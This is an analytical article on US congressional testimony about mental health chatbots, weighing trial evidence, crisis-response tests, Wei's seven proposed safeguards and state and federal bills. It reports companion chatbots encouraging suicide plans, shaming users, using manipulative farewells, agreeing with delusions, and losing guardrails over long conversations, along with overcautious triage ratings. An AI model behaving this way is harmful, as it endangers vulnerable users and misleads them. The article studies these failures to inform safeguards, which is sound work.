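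Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make the treatment look more effective than it is. People on the list know they are not yet being treated, while those in the treatment group expect to improve and receive regular attention, both of which can lift their mood whatever the treatment contains. Some of those waiting may also put off seeking other help because they expect to start soon. The comparison can show that having Therabot is better than waiting, but not how much of the improvement comes from the therapy.

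Wei also doesn't make clear whether 51% is the fall in users' own symptoms or the difference between the two groups. If depression scores fell from 20 to 10 among people with a chatbot and from 20 to 15 among those on the waiting list, the chatbot group would have improved by 50%, but half of that improvement would have happened anyway.

Wei also cites a trial that compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists for 104 women with anxiety in an active war zone. After four weeks, anxiety had fallen by 30 to 35% among the women who used Friend and by 45 to 50% among those who saw a therapist. Human therapy is a more demanding comparison than a waiting list. But Wei mentions no untreated group, so readers can't tell how much anxiety would have fallen without treatment. In the spoken statement, Wei gave the results as 30% for the chatbot and 50% for therapists, which is the widest gap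 the ranges allow.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 randomised trials. It found improvements in depression and anxiety after eight weeks, but no significant benefit at three months. The effect may have faded, or too few people may have remained in the trials for the researchers to detect it. Wei concludes that the field needs longer studies.

Wei expects chatbots to do better with structured methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy than with trauma therapy or Wei's own psychodynamic approach, which often take six months or more. This is a reasonable guess, but Wei cites no trial that compares how well chatbots deliver these therapies.

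### Wei and Torous on whether therapy chatbots work

Wei told Representative Balderson that "we are seeing some promising results". Earlier in the hearing, Torous had said that no well-designed, peer-reviewed and replicated research showed that any chatbot making mental health claims meaningfully improved clinical outcomes.

Wei and Torous were partly talking about the same trial. In *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI*, Torous criticises a randomised trial of a chatbot for depression and anxiety because "everything beats a waitlist control", and the footnote leads to a published letter about the Therabot trial. Wei acknowledges the same weakness in a footnote and in the answer to Balderson, but disagrees with Torous about how much a first positive result is worth. Torous asks for replication, which no single trial can provide.

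Torous also proposed a better comparison, in which one group receives therapy from a chatbot while another talks to ChatGPT about the weather. Both groups would experience the novelty and attention of talking to a chatbot, so any difference between them would be easier to credit to the therapy. Fang and colleagues used a similar design to study everyday conversation, assigning some people personal topics such as gratitude and others impersonal topics such as the history of technology. But they did not recruit patients or test a treatment.

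Wei and Torous agree more than their words "promising" and "None" suggest. Torous writes that millions of Americans get some support from AI and that research by Torous's team has shown benefits. At the hearing, Torous compared a good chatbot to a self-help book, which can teach people a lot but should direct them to a person when their problems are more serious. Wei likewise wants clinicians to supervise therapy chatbots and does not think chatbots can safely replace clinicians.

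It is fair to call Therabot promising if that means a larger trial with a better control group is worth funding. But this is not a reason to recommend the therapy chatbots people can get, because Therabot was not on the market at the time of the hearing, and Wei warned that many of the available products had no peer-reviewed testing.

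## Failures in a crisis and the safeguards Wei proposes

Some people who confide in chatbots are in immediate danger. Wei calls a chatbot's failure to recognise acute distress or respond to it properly "crisis blindness", and proposes seven safeguards against this and the other risks. The testimony's evidence for crisis blindness comes mainly from two 2025 tests in which researchers wrote to chatbots as imagined users.

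### The tests Wei cites

The figures on teenagers come from Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*. They tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general-purpose. One researcher played a teenager in three scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

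| Chatbot's response | AI companions | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised the need for more care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

Companions did worse even on empathy, although companies sell them as friends. "Appropriate" here means the top grade on a three-point scale, so the other 78% of companion responses include middling ones as well as bad ones. The researchers ran each scenario only once per chatbot, and a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Even so, the gap between the two groups is too wide to be due to chance.

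Wei's comparison with human therapists comes from *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). (Wei's footnote misnames the first author, Jared Moore, as "Jacob".) A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Sixteen therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Wei gives a range of 60 to 80% for general-purpose models.

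Wei told the subcommittee that chatbots responded appropriately to "suicidal or delusional prompts" 60 to 80% of the time. That range is too generous for delusions, which matter for AI psychosis. The models almost always handled mania well and responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and Meta's largest model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. In one case, every model failed to contradict the false belief, though all of them invited the user to say more about it.

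The figure of about 50% for commercial therapy chatbots is less reliable because it is based on only about 50 replies. Moore and colleagues tested five products with the same ten messages. One of the five was a "Therapist" character on Character.AI, which would count as a companion under Wei's own categories. The result is a reason for caution about the chatbots people find when they search for therapy, but it is weak evidence about products that clinicians have developed and monitored.

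### How newer chatbots perform

Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared products available between May and July 2026. They had a language model play six people of different ages in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person had suicidal thoughts in every conversation and also had a plan in half of them. A second model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour in the replies, such as shaming the user or encouraging the plan.

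| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap Brewster and colleagues found remained, with crisis referral rates of 5.4% for the companions and 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. The companions also did worse when the danger was greater. Replika averaged 6 harmful flags per conversation when the person had suicidal thoughts and 18 when the person had a suicide plan, whereas GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

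Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, but it did about as badly as the companions, so a product's category is only a rough guide to its safety. Grok also fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still produced harmful replies. "Blindness" is therefore a misleading name for part of the problem, although Wei's definition covers poor responses as well as missed signs.

Torous's warning about language models that grade other models applies here, because six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags but not how GPT-5.4 applied them. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) did check their automated judge against clinicians, and the two agreed on 94% of items. They tested 33 models with 200 simulated patients, most of whom faced suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse.

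The best models scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk, and the weakest scored 52. Nearly all did well on basic clinical judgement, but they differed in how well they explored the risk, with scores from 22 to 93. A model might offer sympathy and a helpline number, for example, but never ask whether the person is alone. The low scores support Wei's complaint that chatbots ask too few questions, at least for the weaker models. But Vowels and colleagues tested the underlying models, not the apps that people use, and a company can build an unsafe companion on a capable model by giving it the wrong instructions.

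A further test suggests that current chatbots usually err on the side of caution. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked each chatbot how soon the people in 112 invented cases needed care. The chatbots rated 5.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, but 97% of their errors overstated the urgency. Too much caution can also do harm, since someone sent to hospital for an ordinary low mood may ignore the next warning.

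The emergencies the chatbots missed are relevant to psychosis. The chatbots often detected that a person was deteriorating badly, but gave a lower rating because the person was not suicidal or violent. The test was also easier than real life, because each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, while someone in a crisis may write one vague line.

### Risks to teenagers

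Wei told the subcommittee that 13- and 14-year-olds tend to trust AI more than older teenagers do. Wei cited the Common Sense Media survey, in which a third of teenagers who used companions had discussed something serious with one instead of a person. About the same share had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. If a teenager has told only a companion about an assault, and the companion doesn't refer them to help, an adult may never find out.

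Wei advises parents to watch for trouble ending conversations, lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and withdrawal from family or friends. These signs are reasons to talk to a child, but they don't prove that a chatbot is to blame, since they could also point to depression or bullying. Wei said nobody knows the long-term psychological effects on adolescents.

### The seven safeguards

Wei proposes seven measures and presents them as parts of a single approach.

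| Safeguard | What a company would have to do | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish intended uses, known risks, data practices and crisis protocols, and report how often users show signs of crisis or dependence | Outsiders can't tell how common harm is |
| Informed consent | Explain the chatbot's limits in plain language, and remind users when it matters that it is neither human nor a licensed clinician | Users mistake a chatbot for a person or a therapist |
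| Independent validation | Have outside experts test products marketed for mental health, and repeat the tests as models change | Companies sell therapy chatbots without clinical evidence |
| Human oversight | Provide a route to human review, and keep anonymised logs of crises and response times | Crisis blindness |
| Privacy | Filter out sensitive data, make it easy to opt out, and collect no data from children by default | Users share secrets without the legal protection they would have with a doctor |
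| Ethical design | Remove dark patterns, and review the design before, during and after launch | Emotional dependence and manipulative farewells |
| Research and monitoring | Report harms, and work with researchers and regulators | Some harms appear only after launch |

The last measure includes adverse-event reporting, which resembles the systems that collect reports of drug side effects. Suppose three psychiatrists in different cities each admit a patient whose delusions grew during long chatbot conversations. Each may think the case is a curiosity. If all three file reports, a regulator might notice that the cases began soon after the same software update. Wei suggests starting with the most serious harms so that minor complaints do not overwhelm the system.

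Human oversight would be the hardest measure to carry out at scale. If one reviewer could assess 100 conversations a day, ChatGPT alone would need about 2,000 reviewers working five days a week to cover the roughly one million weekly users who show signs of suicide planning. They would also read some of users' most private messages, which conflicts with the privacy safeguard. Vowels and colleagues add that a general-purpose chatbot usually can't verify where a user is or confirm that help arrived.

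None of the seven measures mentions sycophancy, which Wei blames for strengthening false beliefs. The closest is ethical design, under which chatbots would model healthy relationships and boundaries. But a company could remove every manipulative farewell and still sell a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions.

### Layers of protection

Wei does not expect any one safeguard to be enough. When Representative Guthrie asked about age checks, Wei described the "Swiss cheese model" from patient safety, according to Rev's transcript. In that model, each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and harm occurs only when the holes line up.

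How much protection several safeguards provide together depends on whether they miss the same crises. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has three layers of protection, each of which misses 20% of crises: its own training, a separate program that scans for danger, and people who review a sample of conversations. If the misses are independent, all three layers will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of crises, or 8 in 1,000.

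If each layer missed half of the crises in conversations that have gone on for weeks, the three together would miss 12.5%, or 125 in 1,000. If they also missed the same people, for instance because all of them relied on an explicit mention of suicide, three layers would be no better than one.

Torous said his team had noticed in reports of harm that guardrails quickly disappear when conversations go on for days, weeks or months. The tests by Liao and Vowels and their colleagues stopped at 20 turns, so a chatbot that scored well might still behave badly after a month of nightly use. Companies could make the layers more independent by having the scanning program read a user's recent messages without the long history that may have weakened the chatbot's own guardrails. Human reviewers would also need to see some conversations that the program had not flagged, so that they could catch what it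 missed.

### Disclosures, age checks and audits

Wei is openly unsure about several popular safeguards, including notices telling users that a chatbot is not human. Wei recommends these notices in the testimony, but says that little or no research suggests they reduce dependence or overuse, or improve reality-based thinking. King, who has studied disclosures, told the subcommittee that people do not notice them or take them to heart. Torous was more favourable, because a permanent notice is cheap and could stay in place until companies have something better. A notice may be worth having as a stopgap, as long as companies don't use it as an excuse to skip harder measures.

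Wei passed on a colleague's view that most age-verification systems are unreliable and that the reliable ones need biometric data, such as a scan of the child's face. Protecting children would then mean collecting more sensitive information about them. Brewster and colleagues found that only 9 of their 25 chatbots had any age verification, and they counted entering a date of birth as verification.

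Even so, Wei praised OpenAI's plan to identify teenage users and block conversations about suicide methods, including when a teenager gives a false reason for asking. Wei also listed age checks among the protections that teenagers should have by default. The two positions are compatible if age checks are one imperfect layer among several. Torous objected that an age check only restricts access to a product that remains dangerous. This is a good argument against relying on age checks alone, which also do nothing to protect adult users.

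Wei notes that others have proposed outside audits to uncover bias and safety problems, but says that audits "may not always be the best solution". Wei does not explain why in the testimony. One difficulty is that a company can change a chatbot the week after an audit. Independent validation has the same problem, so Wei wants companies to repeat it.

### What the witnesses wanted from Congress

Representative Allen asked what Congress should require of companies that make general-purpose chatbots. Wei said the first step should be to make the companies disclose how often users are in crisis, what protocols the companies have, how they handle these cases, and how many users have problems with reality testing.

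This is a sensible place to start, because nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing how often it fails. But the numbers would be useful only if companies counted the same things. A company that searched carefully for signs of delusion would report more cases than one that barely looked, and so would seem more dangerous. *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025) proposes standard reporting categories, which should also cover harms that users describe.

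King also went further than Wei on privacy. King had studied six American developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default, and that half appeared to keep the chats indefinitely. King asked Congress for a federal privacy law, an end to training on chats by default, and rules requiring developers to remove personal information before training. Developers would also have to exclude whole conversations about health by default. Other design rules could limit the length and frequency of chat sessions, which would address heavy use more directly than anything on Wei's list.

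Torous concentrated on evidence, proposing neutral research by the National Institutes of Health and public benchmarks so that companies would compete on safety. Torous also wanted to close a loophole in medical device regulation. A company can avoid Food and Drug Administration scrutiny by saying its chatbot reduces "stress" rather than anxiety, or helps with "mood" rather than depression.

The same loophole weakens Wei's proposal for independent validation, which covers chatbots "marketed for mental health purposes". A company could avoid the requirement by wording its marketing carefully, and most general-purpose chatbots would not be covered. A rule based on how people use a product would cover more chatbots than one based on advertising.

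### Is the list too general to enforce?

Wei's list sets no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, and does not say which agency should be in charge. Some items would still be easy to turn into rules, because an inspector can check whether a company keeps a log of crises and how long it took to respond. "Model healthy relationships" is much harder to check. If a companion tells a user that it missed him, one inspector might call this warmth and another manipulation.

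The vagueness is partly deliberate, since Wei writes that researchers don't yet know which rules reduce mental health risks. That is a good reason to demand data before banning particular features, but a weaker reason to leave crisis protocols vague, because the danger there is already clear.

Lawmakers have written more specific rules. California had already passed SB 243, which requires companies to report each year how often their companion chatbots refer users to crisis services. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

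However, specific rules depend on how they define the products they cover, and companies have an interest in narrow definitions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Judging by Grok's results, a law that covers only products sold as companions could miss a general-purpose chatbot that is just as harmful.

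### Laws and company measures since 2025

Several measures came before Wei's testimony at the hearing, including SB 243 and the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. The Federal Trade Commission also began an inquiry that month into how seven chatbot companies protect children and teenagers. Wei welcomed parental controls but said it was too early to know whether they offered enough protection.

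By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, opposes age verification and blanket bans and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. Wei has similar doubts about age checks but wants companies to do more, including human oversight and clinical testing.

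The U.S. House passed a package of online safety measures for children in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, including some on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A separate Senate bill would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

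These bills share some of Wei's aims, but so do many other people's proposals, and the overlap is not evidence that Wei influenced the bills. The bills also focus on minors, while several of the cases that led to the hearing involved adults, whom age limits or parental controls would not have protected.
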